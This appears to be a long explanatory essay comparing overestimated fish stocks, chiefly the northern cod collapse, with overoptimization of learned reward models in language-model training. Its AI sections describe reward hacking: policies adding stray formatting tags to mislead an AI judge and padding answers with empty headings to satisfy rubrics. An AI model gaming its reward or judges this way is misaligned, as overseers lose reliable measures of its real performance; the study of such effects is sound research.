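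The department had adopted a "50% rule" in 1988 because the fishing industry complained that large, sudden changes were disruptive. The rule set each new limit halfway between the previous one and the catch that would meet the target. If the target catch is steady, the rule halves the gap between the limit and the target catch every year. But if the stock is shrinking, the limit may never come down to the target catch. If the target catch falls by 30% a year, for example, the limit settles at 75% above it. If the target catch halves every year, the limit exceeds it by a growing proportion.

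For 1991 the scientific committee listed three options:

| Basis for the limit | Catch in 1991 |
|---|---|
| Target fishing mortality | 100,000 tonnes |
| The 50% rule | 150,000 tonnes |
| Twice the target fishing mortality | 170,000 tonnes |

The committee also advised that fishing did not need to come down to the target that year. As a result, the advisory group of industry and government representatives never considered the lowest option. It debated 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000 tonnes, the last of which would have left the limit unchanged. Hutchings and colleagues note that the group received little information about how likely the stock was to grow under each option. The minister chose 190,000 tonnes, and the fishery closed the following year. The chosen limit was nearly twice the target catch and exceeded even the option for fishing at double the target rate.

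Doubleday defended the department before the House of Commons FISH Committee, accusing Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich of quoting documents selectively. Doubleday said that no country had published risk analyses with its stock assessments in the 1980s. Scientists at the time believed that cod could withstand some overfishing, because no cod stock had collapsed in living memory. Doubleday had also seen no advance forecast of the collapse.

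In 1990, Harris's panel saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival and recommended less fishing, not a closure. But the 1986 warnings were about the harvest rate, which the committee's own figures showed was far above the target, so they did not depend on anyone foreseeing a collapse.

When the fishery closed, managers again received a forecast that understated the uncertainty. A government press release projected that spawning biomass would rise more than sixfold in two years, to as much as 600,000 tonnes. According to Hutchings and colleagues, this required growth of 126 to 200% a year, while published estimates for northern cod ranged from 9 to 19%. The release's "high" and "low" projections came from two ways of fitting the data. Each assumed that its estimate of the current stock was exact, so the two did not form a range of error, though they looked like one. The government used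 the two-year forecast to plan income support for people who had lost their work.

Those published growth rates also suggest that the target was too high. They correspond to values of r between 0.09 and 0.17. The best harvest rate in the Schaefer model is r/2, so it would be below 9%. The comparison is rough, because the target applied only to fish large enough to catch. But Rose and colleagues also think that a sustainable harvest was about 10% of the biomass, or half the target. If they are right, the rule would have been unsafe even with a perfect estimate of the stock.

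### A fleet built for a larger stock

The stock's recovery after 1977 was partly real. Foreign fleets had left most of the fishing grounds, and several strong broods were growing up. Catch rates rose so quickly that critics called the assessments too pessimistic, according to *Learning from History* (1996), a review by Canada's Fisheries Resource Conservation Council (FRCC), an advisory body.

In 1977 the fleet was already large enough to take everything a rebuilt stock could yield. Despite repeated warnings about this, owners replaced old wooden trawlers with more powerful steel and fibreglass vessels. Optimistic long-term forecasts encouraged the investment, and Canada subsidised it, as Schijns and colleagues point out.

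A later assessment therefore could not undo all the effects of the overestimate. Scientists could revise their estimate of the stock in a single year, but vessel owners still had loans to repay. According to the FRCC, the fleet became harder to keep within its limits as its capacity grew. This probably also strengthened the resistance to sudden cuts that produced the 50% rule.

Some catches fell outside the Canadian limits. Part of the stock lived beyond the 200-mile line, where an international body proposed a limit of about 36,000 tonnes for European Community vessels in 1986, but those vessels reported catching about 100,000 tonnes. Crews also threw back fish that were too small or damaged to sell. In submissions to Harris's panel, fishermen put these losses at 2 to 10% of the retained catch for traps and up to 15% for gillnets. The panel found no sign that the assessments counted them.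 Because assessors reconstructed the stock from catch records, missing catches distorted their estimates of both the stock and the amount of fishing.

### Disputed causes

Researchers broadly agree that decades of overfishing depleted northern cod, but they disagree about how much the catch-rate data contributed and whether environmental conditions turned a decline into a collapse.

Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, re-estimated the stock's history from survey data alone and compared the results with estimates that also used catch rates. The catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

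This weakens the popular account that the stock collapsed because hyperstability misled the assessors. Catch rates may still have misled them, because rising fishing efficiency can bias the rates even if each boat's catch rate is proportional to abundance. The timing also counts against the popular account, since the overestimates that Winters and the Harris panel identified date from before 1989, while the extreme crowding in the Bonavista corridor came later. Hyperstability probably did more to hide the last stage of the decline than to cause the earlier overestimates.

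Another explanation is that too few young cod joined the stock. The FRCC concluded that weak broods during the 1980s, together with very heavy fishing, caused the rapid declines in eastern Canada. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, tested this idea on six Canadian cod stocks that had collapsed by 1993. They found no detectable difference in size between earlier broods and those that should have supplied most of the spawners when the stocks collapsed. Their method would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%.

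Reconstructions from catch records do show such a decline. Myers and colleagues suspect this is because crews discarded more young fish as fishing intensified. Discarded fish never enter the records, so their brood appears to have been small from the start. In all six stocks, high mortality among young cod went with high mortality among adults, as we would expect if this explanation is right. The evidence is indirect because nobody had measured the discards properly, but it shows how overfishing can produce data that make a decline look natural.

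Other assessors thought that cod had begun dying of natural causes at a much higher rate. In *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, Myers and Cadigan (1994) traced this conclusion to an assumption that the survey's errors for different ages of fish were independent. A survey done at the wrong time may miss cod of every age, and treating the ages as independent makes that one bad survey look like several separate confirmations that cod are scarce. Myers and Cadigan's own analysis pointed to overfishing.

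The longest dispute is about whether the cod moved. Newfoundland waters were close to their coldest on record in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and capelin, the cod's main prey, shifted south. Rose and colleagues argue that northern cod also moved south, which made them easier for Canadian and foreign fleets to catch. Their most striking evidence is that the blood of cod caught in the south contained far more natural antifreeze from 1991 onward than in the previous decade. Winters had not become more severe, so the researchers infer that these fish had come from farther north. Southern cod of a given age also became about 25% lighter, close to the weight of northern cod.

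*Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* (Hutchings, 1996) found no such shift and named excessive fishing as the only significant cause. Very dense survey hauls of over 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% of the total until 1992, then fell to zero. Hutchings proposed that northern cod formed a small, constant number of dense schools, which fish from the surrounding waters kept refilling. Boats working those schools would see little change until the surrounding waters were nearly empty.

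Catch rates would be misleading under either account, because the fish stay dense where the boats are. But the continued decline after the closure is easier to explain if the cod moved. Rose and colleagues estimate that the biomass in the Bonavista corridor fell from about 100,000 tonnes in 1992 to a few thousand in 1994. In 1993 they found a large group of similar fish farther east, beyond the 200-mile line, where foreign vessels could still fish. If they are right, a harvest rate that the stock could sustain in the earlier, warmer years would have been more dangerous by 1990, even with an accurate count of the fish.

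### Peruvian anchoveta and Bering Sea snow crab

A change in the environment played a clearer part in the collapse of the Peruvian anchoveta, a small fish that supported the world's largest fishery around 1970. Milner Schaefer applied the model described earlier to this stock and estimated in *Men, Birds and Anchovies in the Peru Current* (1970) that people and seabirds together could take about 10 million tonnes a year. In 1970, Peru's fleet alone landed more than 12 million tonnes.

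In 1972 a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the eastern Pacific, reached the coast. Few young fish joined the stock, and the surviving adults crowded into the remaining cool water near the shore, where boats could catch them easily. Landings fell below 2 million tonnes in 1973 and did not pass 10 million again until the 1990s.

Overfishing contributed to the anchoveta collapse, since the fleet was taking more than the model allowed. But keeping to the limit might not have been enough, because Schaefer had estimated it from years with better conditions. In the Schaefer model, if warm water halves the stock's growth rate, r, it also halves the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). A fleet that keeps taking the old MSY is then taking twice the new one. The northern cod surveys of the mid-1980s already contained evidence that the assessments were too high, but anchoveta managers could not have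 predicted the yield after 1972 even from a model that fit the past data perfectly. They needed to notice the change and cut catches quickly, and the crowding of fish near the shore made the change harder to see.

The catch limit had even less to do with the collapse of snow crab in the eastern Bering Sea. More than 10 billion crabs disappeared after 2018, and the population reached a record low in 2021. *The Collapse of Eastern Bering Sea Snow Crab* (Cody Szuwalski and colleagues, 2023) links the loss to a marine heatwave in 2018 and 2019. The crabs needed more food in the warmer water and had less space to find it in, so many probably starved. Alaska closed the fishery in 2022, but a lower catch limit in earlier years would probably not have prevented the collapse.

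## How far a learned reward model can be optimized

In experiments on reward models, researchers can choose a true reward, train a proxy to approximate it, and measure the true reward while they optimize the proxy as hard as they like. They can also rerun the experiment under different conditions. By contrast, no one can rerun the northern cod fishery with a different quota or look up how many cod there really were.

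In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens to the true reward when a language model is optimized against a learned reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a language model against each proxy, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

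### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues tried various formulas and kept the two that fitted best. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original policy, and α and β are numbers that depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which the gold score first rises, and β determines how soon the proxy's errors cancel the gain. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty strength, which has the same symbol. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which tuning leads to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

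The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very light tuning.

The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

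As an illustration, with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Responses drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Drawing ten responses achieves more than four fifths of the possible gain. The gain peaks at 148 responses, and drawing 1,000 instead loses only 5% of it.

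The best-of-n formula has the same form as the steady catch in the Schaefer model, hK(1 − h/r), where h is the harvest rate, K the carrying capacity and r the intrinsic growth rate. Both curves peak halfway to the point where the gain disappears, and in both, the share of the peak lost by missing the optimum is the square of the proportional error in d or h. The likeness is only algebraic, because Schaefer's curve follows from an assumption about how fish populations grow, whereas Gao and colleagues chose their formula because it fitted their results.

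### Model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher score, but both policies' scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimizing against them gave almost no gain. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons was no better than training once, but training once on 8,000 was much better.

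Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, training settled at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence did not change. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

More recent work suggests that the path a model takes during training matters, as well as how far it moves. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts, again judged by a gold model. In some runs they regularly reset the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62% to 78%. No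 fixed penalty strength achieved the same gold score. But the resets made no difference for one of the four models they tested.

Their explanation is that a proxy is most often wrong at sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy makes the score drop, so they also tried penalizing the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy toward flatter regions. The table gives the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems after training with different rewards. The model started at 37.5%.

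| Training method | Reward from a rule that checks the answer | Reward from an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The AI judge was a small model that was given the correct answer, yet training against it without a KL penalty destroyed almost all of the policy's ability. In similar runs with a smaller policy, Ackermann and colleagues found that the policy added stray brackets and formatting tags that led the judge to give wrong scores. The KL penalty prevented most of this damage. With the rule-based reward, the penalty brought no benefit and cut the smaller policy's accuracy from 52% to 44%. Some developers now leave the penalty out when a rule checks the answers.

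A KL limit also does not correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a last-resort hedge, because the policy still maximizes the same flawed proxy, only over a smaller range.

### A ceiling set by the data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a simple formula for how much. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed one. The attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is now the divergence budget.

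They derive this from a simplified model. There is a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the responses relevant. Under these assumptions, no method of using the comparisons can beat this limit:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two halves, one for each quantity in the brackets.

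A divergence budget of K nats limits how much optimization can raise the average reward. The original policy picks responses without knowing their rewards, so the reward it gets is a normal draw, with standard deviation σ. By a standard inequality, a shift of K nats can then raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive number t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Roughly, K nats are enough to pick the best of e^K draws, and the best of that many normal draws lies about σ√(2K) above the mean.

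A dataset of M comparisons includes at most 2M different responses. It contains no information about any other response, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. About 2pM of the 2M responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even a developer who knew the exact reward of each relevant response could do no better than pick the best one, for an average gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Optimization of a learned reward model is limited both by how many candidates the budget lets the policy choose among and by how many of those the data provide any information about. The lower of these limits determines how far optimization can go.

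Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to the limit by selecting about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair once, which gives a complete ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, a developer could rank about 775 responses this way. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so when data are the constraint, the gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of about √2. If the labels are noisy, ranking the responses by the share of comparisons they win works almost as well once the set is large.

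### What more comparisons buy

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the ceiling slowly. If every comparison is relevant (p = 1) and the divergence budget is not the constraint, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the natural logarithm, from 6.9 to 13.8. This raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 40%.

Adding comparisons raises the ceiling more when few of them are relevant to any one prompt. If p is 0.01, the same increase takes the number of usable comparisons from 10 to 10,000. The logarithm quadruples, so the ceiling roughly doubles.

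The practical advice is to set K near log(pM), the logarithm of the usable data. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For 300,000 comparisons, the budget would be about 12.6 nats if p = 1 and about 8 nats if p = 0.01. The smaller budget corresponds to best-of-n sampling with n of roughly 8,000. However, p is a stand-in for how well preference data carry over from one prompt to another, and developers cannot measure it directly. The rule therefore gives a rough scale for the budget and shows how slowly it should grow as data accumulate.

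The theorem's ceiling becomes flat, rather than falling, once K exceeds the logarithm of the usable data. The proxy in the proof assigns each response its expected true reward given the data, like Smith and Winkler's shrunken estimates, so optimizing it past that point does no harm. Ordinary training does not guarantee a proxy of that quality, so the evidence that exceeding the budget is harmful comes from experiments.

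### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of their formula using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from up to 1,000 prompts. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the value of n at which the gold score peaked for each prompt.

With noise-free labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks. In a second set of runs, where random noise reversed about a third of the labels, the curve still explained about 95 to 96%. A curve of this form also fit when best-of-n sampling was replaced with a reweighting of the responses that imitates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

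The experiments favor a logarithmic curve over M or its square root, but they barely distinguish log M from the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, M explained 57% of the variation, the square root of M 80%, log M 99.0%, and the square root of log M 99.2%. With noisy labels, log M did slightly better than its square root. Both logarithmic curves show steeply diminishing returns and have almost the same shape over the range tested, separating only beyond it. For a further thousandfold increase in data, the square root of log M predicts an additional gain about 0.85 times the gain across the whole experiment, while log M predicts about 1.1 times that gain.

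The fit also includes a free starting level, a, so it supports the shape of the curve but not the exact figure of 40%. The largest n corresponds to about 8 nats, so the experiment did not test the 12.6 nats that the rule would allow for 300,000 fully relevant comparisons. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

### Rubrics and AI judges

The same rise and fall occurs with the rubrics that developers now use for open-ended tasks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with a cheap AI judge grading its answers. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on separate medical questions, and both this judge and a stronger one from another company graded the answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so developers would not normally use it for every training response.

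Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and began to decline, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The stronger judge's score fell much more steeply on science questions, from about 68% to 46% by step 600. A constant bias in either judge could not produce this pattern, because it would shift a whole curve up or down without changing its shape. A bias that changed with the policy could, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria such as good organization but added little content.

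To counter this, they left out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. This barely changed the peak but slowed the decline. On the science questions, the model finished at about 53% instead of 46%.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a less regular pattern in creative writing. Their judges compared two stories and named the better one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the winner. The gold model was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. When they weakened the KL constraint fiftyfold, the policy's best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on the kind of Elo scale used to rank chess players. They found no point at which loosening the constraint did harm. But the recorded KL divergence at these peaks was at most about 0.9, so the runs may have covered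 only the rising part of the curve.

In other runs from the same study, ratings did fall after peaking. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. With one of these judges, the largest policy peaked around step 130 of 460 and then declined, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. The judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold model more often than verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the policies they trained had lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

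### Why some curves never fall

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example, a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the responses correctly, so optimizing it further never lowers the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as optimization increases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline.

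Researchers can study these shapes without a gold model by using mathematics problems, because they can check which answers are right. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) reports results from using six leading reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem. As n increased, accuracy improved steadily in some cases and rose and then fell in others. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall on school mathematics problems. So the decline is not just an artefact of using one reward model to judge another.

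Yano and colleagues explain the difference by the highest scores. Best-of-n sampling gives a right answer only if the top-scoring right answer beats the top-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. For small n the higher average wins. For large n the wider spread wins, because it produces more extreme scores. The top scores of the two groups are about equal when

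n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

These errors depend on answer quality, unlike the normally distributed errors in the earlier best-of-1,000 example. Yano and colleagues found the wider spread among wrong answers in most of the reward models they examined.

The turning point is extremely sensitive to the spread. In the following illustration, right answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1:

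| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | How often a right answer outscores a wrong one | Approximate n at the turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 74% | 270,000 |
| 1.3 | 73% | 260 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 7 |

The formula is only approximate, especially for small n, but three reward models that look almost equally accurate on pairs of answers could still differ enormously in how far they can be optimized. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly concludes that the results of training with rubrics depend mainly on how accurate the proxy is among the best responses.

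### What a gold model cannot show

Researchers can use a gold model to measure how far a proxy departs from it, but the gold model itself imitates human judgment imperfectly. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. People may also choose responses that only appear to be what they want. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained with human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

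In one of the paper's examples, the gold model wrongly scored the more heavily optimized answer higher. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, best-of-n sampling picked the correct answer, a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000 draws, it picked a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

The creative writing experiments raise the same doubt on a larger scale. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues had a different AI judge compare stories from the two kinds of training. It chose those from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, too close to even to confirm the gold model's ranking.

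Proxies trained on a gold model's labels can learn its mistakes. Optimization can then exploit a shared mistake without lowering the gold score, so human-judged quality may peak earlier than the gold score does. The random label noise in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues does not test for this, because random errors, unlike shared ones, tend to average out. Winters had warned of a similar shared bias in the two northern cod indices.

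## Checking the model against independent measurements

Neither fisheries managers nor AI developers have a gold model to check their own against. To find out that a model is wrong while they still rely on it, they need a second measurement that does not share its errors. Fisheries scientists compare research surveys with fleet data, or old assessments with newer ones.

### Surveys and fleet data

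If a research survey's index and the fleet's catch rate are both proportional to biomass, their ratio is the same every year.

Suppose the survey index falls from 100 to 60 over five years while the catch rate rises from 100 to 110. The ratio of catch rate to survey index has risen from 1.0 to 1.83. The boats may have become more efficient, the fish may have crowded onto the fishing grounds, or the survey may be missing fish. The ratio alone can't distinguish these explanations, so assessors need other evidence, such as records of engine power, maps of where boats fished, and the dates of the surveys. In 1986, the northern cod assessors skipped this step and assumed the truth lay between their two indices.

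Atlantic herring was another such case. *Uncertainty in stock assessment estimates for New England groundfish* (Wiedenmann and Jensen, 2018) cites work from 1985 in which herring catch rates rose as stocks declined, which inflated the biomass estimates.

Surveys inside no-fishing reserves can help separate the effects of fishing from those of the environment. If fish numbers fall both inside and outside a reserve, warming water or pollution is a likely cause, but if they fall only outside it, fishing is a likely cause.

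### Retrospective analysis

Each assessment estimates the stock's biomass for the current year and every past year. When assessors add new data and refit the model, they get new estimates for all those years. Some revision is normal, but if the old estimates nearly always turn out too high, the assessments have a retrospective bias. In *A closed-loop simulation framework and indicator approach*, Huynh, Legault and colleagues (2022) note that other researchers have blamed this pattern for persistent overfishing.

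Assessors don't have to wait for new data to look for it. They can delete the most recent year of data, refit the model, and compare its estimate for the last remaining year with the estimate from the full data. They then delete another year and repeat, usually five to seven times. Here is an invented example in which the full data run to 2025, with biomass in thousands of tonnes:

| Last year of data kept | Estimate for that year from the shortened data | Estimate for that year from the full data | Overestimate |
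|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 130 | 104 | 25% |
| 2023 | 132 | 110 | 20% |
| 2022 | 156 | 120 | 30% |
| 2021 | 150 | 125 | 20% |
| 2020 | 169 | 130 | 30% |

The average overestimate, here 25%, is called Mohn's rho. If the full model estimates the 2025 biomass at 100,000 tonnes, an assessor who expects the pattern to continue divides by 1.25 and reports 80,000. Assessors of several New England stocks have made this adjustment.

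The method tests a model only against itself. If crews have always hidden a third of their catch, every refit contains the same error and Mohn's rho can be zero. The method also keeps the model's structure fixed, whereas assessors change their assumptions and data from one assessment to the next.

Ralston and colleagues (2011) made a broader comparison, using the assessments published at the time for well-studied stocks on the US west coast. Estimates of current biomass varied by about 37% among assessments, while the error calculated within a single assessment was about 18%. Managers who trusted an assessment's own error bars would have thought it about twice as precise as it was.

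### Bias in 230 stocks

Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) made this broader comparison worldwide in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*. They gathered 986 assessments of 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries, and used the newest assessment of each stock as the benchmark. For each of the other 756 assessments, they compared the estimate of spawning biomass in its final year with the benchmark's estimate for the same year.

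The main comparison was of relative biomass, which is a year's biomass divided by the highest biomass in the stock's estimated history. This approximates how far fishing has depleted the stock. Older assessments overstated relative biomass by 11.5% on average, and did so for 152 of the 230 stocks (66%). Nearly all of the bias came from the estimate of current biomass rather than the historical peak.

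Many individual errors were much larger than the average. About 17% of the older estimates were more than 1.5 times the newest estimate, and 8.5% were more than double. In the earlier Schaefer example, a lasting twofold overestimate drove the stock toward zero.

The bias was concentrated in overfished stocks, which Edgar and colleagues defined as those below 40% of peak biomass. According to their statistical model, an assessment made 14 years before the newest one put a collapsed stock (below 10% of its peak) at twice its later estimate. For a stock at its peak, the older assessment was about 19% too low. Assessments were also more biased where the sea was warming quickly and less biased where the data series was long. Recent assessments showed no sign of improvement.

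For overfished stocks, the overestimate was largest in an assessment's latest year, which can make a stock appear to recover when it hasn't. Suppose the true biomass stays at 100,000 tonnes, but an assessment overstates it by 5% for three years ago, 10% for two years ago, 20% for last year and 40% for this year. The assessment then shows growth from 105,000 to 140,000 tonnes. Later assessments correct those estimates but show a new false rise in their own latest years. The stock looks larger than it is and appears to be recovering, so managers have little reason to cut catches.

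GEOMAR's *Fisheries Research Overestimates Fish Stocks* (2024), a press release from a German ocean research centre, gives the example of North Sea sole. Assessments showed recoveries in 2018 and 2021 that disappeared in later assessments. The centre says the mistaken advice led to continued high catches.

The newest assessments put 13 of the 230 stocks below 10% of peak biomass, but Edgar and colleagues think the real number is probably 24. They assumed that the newest assessments are as biased as earlier ones were and corrected for the bias that ten years of hindsight would reveal. The same correction raises the number of stocks below 20%, a common threshold for impaired reproduction, from 41 to 53. *Overfished fisheries are generally much more depleted than indicated by stock assessment models*, a conference abstract by Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), puts the number of collapsed stocks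 at over three times the recognized figure instead of 1.85 times (24 versus 13), so the result may be sensitive to the method of correction.

*Taking stock of global fisheries* (Froese and Pauly, 2024), a commentary on the study, states that 29% of the stocks that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization classes as "maximally sustainably fished" are really overfished. This figure does not match the study, and it probably comes from the ratio of 53 to 41, which is 1.29.

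Froese and Pauly argue that standard models overestimate how productive depleted stocks are. A model with this fault would predict that a depleted stock will rebound, and would show a rebound in the most recent years, when there are few data to contradict it. Froese and Pauly favour simpler models, citing a test on nearly 100 stocks in which a two-parameter model matched the records better than a widely used complex one. Froese led that test, and other researchers have not yet settled the question.

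### Is the newest assessment closest to the truth?

Edgar and colleagues assume that the newest assessment is, on average, the most accurate because it uses the longest data series. The fisheries scientist Steven Cadrin calls their findings "invalid" in *Counting all the fish in the sea may be even trickier than scientists thought* (2024), a New York Times story reprinted in West Hawaii Today. One of his reasons is that newer assessments may be just as prone to error.

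For a given past year, the later estimate uses more complete catch records, but it still shares some errors with the earlier one. If every assessment of a stock assumes too low a rate of natural death or leaves out discarded fish, that error largely cancels out when the estimates are compared. The real bias could therefore be larger or smaller than 11.5%.

Random errors in the newest assessments would make the older estimates look too low as often as too high, so they would not by themselves create an average overstatement. But they could help create the contrast between overfished and healthy stocks. A stock whose newest estimate is too low is more likely to be classed as overfished, and its older estimates will look too high.

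The size of this effect depends on how noisy the assessments are. Suppose a typical stock is at 50% of its peak, and old and new assessments have independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 30%. If the standard deviation of the stocks' true levels is twice as large, stocks that the newest assessments put at 10% of peak would average about 14% in the older ones, and stocks put at 100% would average 87%. The measured gaps were larger, especially for collapsed stocks, but sorting by the newest estimate could explain part of them.

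Edgar and colleagues also classified stocks by their status five years before the final year, and the results hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because an assessment that is too low in one year is usually too low in neighbouring years.

An earlier global analysis, *How consistent is the advice from stock assessments* (2022), found little evidence that final-year estimates were consistently higher or lower than later estimates of the same quantities, but extreme estimates tended to move toward the average later. A manager has only the current estimate, and on this evidence the estimate for a stock that now looks severely depleted is somewhat more likely to be revised up than down. Edgar and colleagues started instead with stocks that turned out to be depleted, and found that they had once looked healthier. The two findings are compatible, and together they favour correcting a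 stock's estimate by its own retrospective record over applying one correction to every stock that looks depleted.

Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, raised other objections in September 2024 (Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council, *153rd Meeting of the Scientific and Statistical Committee*, 2024). He said that assessors already measure retrospective bias with Mohn's rho, and that most overfished stocks declined because environmental changes reduced the number of young fish or because of overfishing unrelated to the advice. According to the minutes, he also said the team should have used geometric means instead of medians. That objection does not affect the 11.5% figure, which is a geometric mean.

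Hilborn accepts that assessments can be badly wrong. *Ray Hilborn presentation* (2024), testimony for a sportfishing association, points out that Pacific halibut has perhaps the best data in the world, yet its assessors have twice in 35 years found they were wrong by perhaps a factor of two. The dispute is mostly about whether such errors lean in one direction. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025) acknowledges that scientists have not agreed on how common the bias is, even though two of the study's authors held Pew fellowships.

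### Overfishing within the catch limits

In New England, overestimates of stock size led to overfishing even though crews caught less than they were allowed. Wiedenmann and Jensen compared targets with results for 15 stocks of cod, haddock, flounder and other groundfish from 2004 to 2014. On average, catches were 29% below target, but harvest rates were 151% above target.

One way to separate bad enforcement from bad science is to divide the harvest rate's ratio to its target by the catch's ratio to its limit. If a fleet catches twice its limit and the harvest rate is twice its target, the result is 1, and enforcement failed. If the fleet catches half its limit and the harvest rate is still twice its target, the result is 4, and the assessment or forecast was wrong. The New England averages give about 3.5, although a few extreme stocks may have raised that figure.

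The largest cause was overestimated abundance. The forecasts also assumed more young fish than appeared. Of the 14 stocks already under rebuilding plans in 2003, nine had still not recovered, although managers had expected most to do so by 2014. Anyone who checked only whether the fleet kept to its limits would have concluded that management was working.

Wiedenmann and Jensen could not say why the assessments were too high. Satterthwaite (2023), in *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science*, suggests one way bias can enter even if every assessment is initially unbiased. US agencies prioritize reassessing stocks in poor condition, and review committees may look harder at pessimistic results. Repeating mainly the pessimistic assessments corrects more underestimates than overestimates.

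For example, suppose that assessment errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, the figure used for the best-studied stocks on the US Pacific coast. If reviewers replace the 20% of assessments furthest below the truth with new, independent ones, the average estimate rises by about 15%. Real reviewers can't choose so precisely, and a repeat assessment usually shares some of the original's error, so the actual bias should be smaller. Satterthwaite's simulations suggest that the bias is unlikely to ruin the advice but could be as large as the difference between commonly used safety margins.

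### Testing the tuned policy

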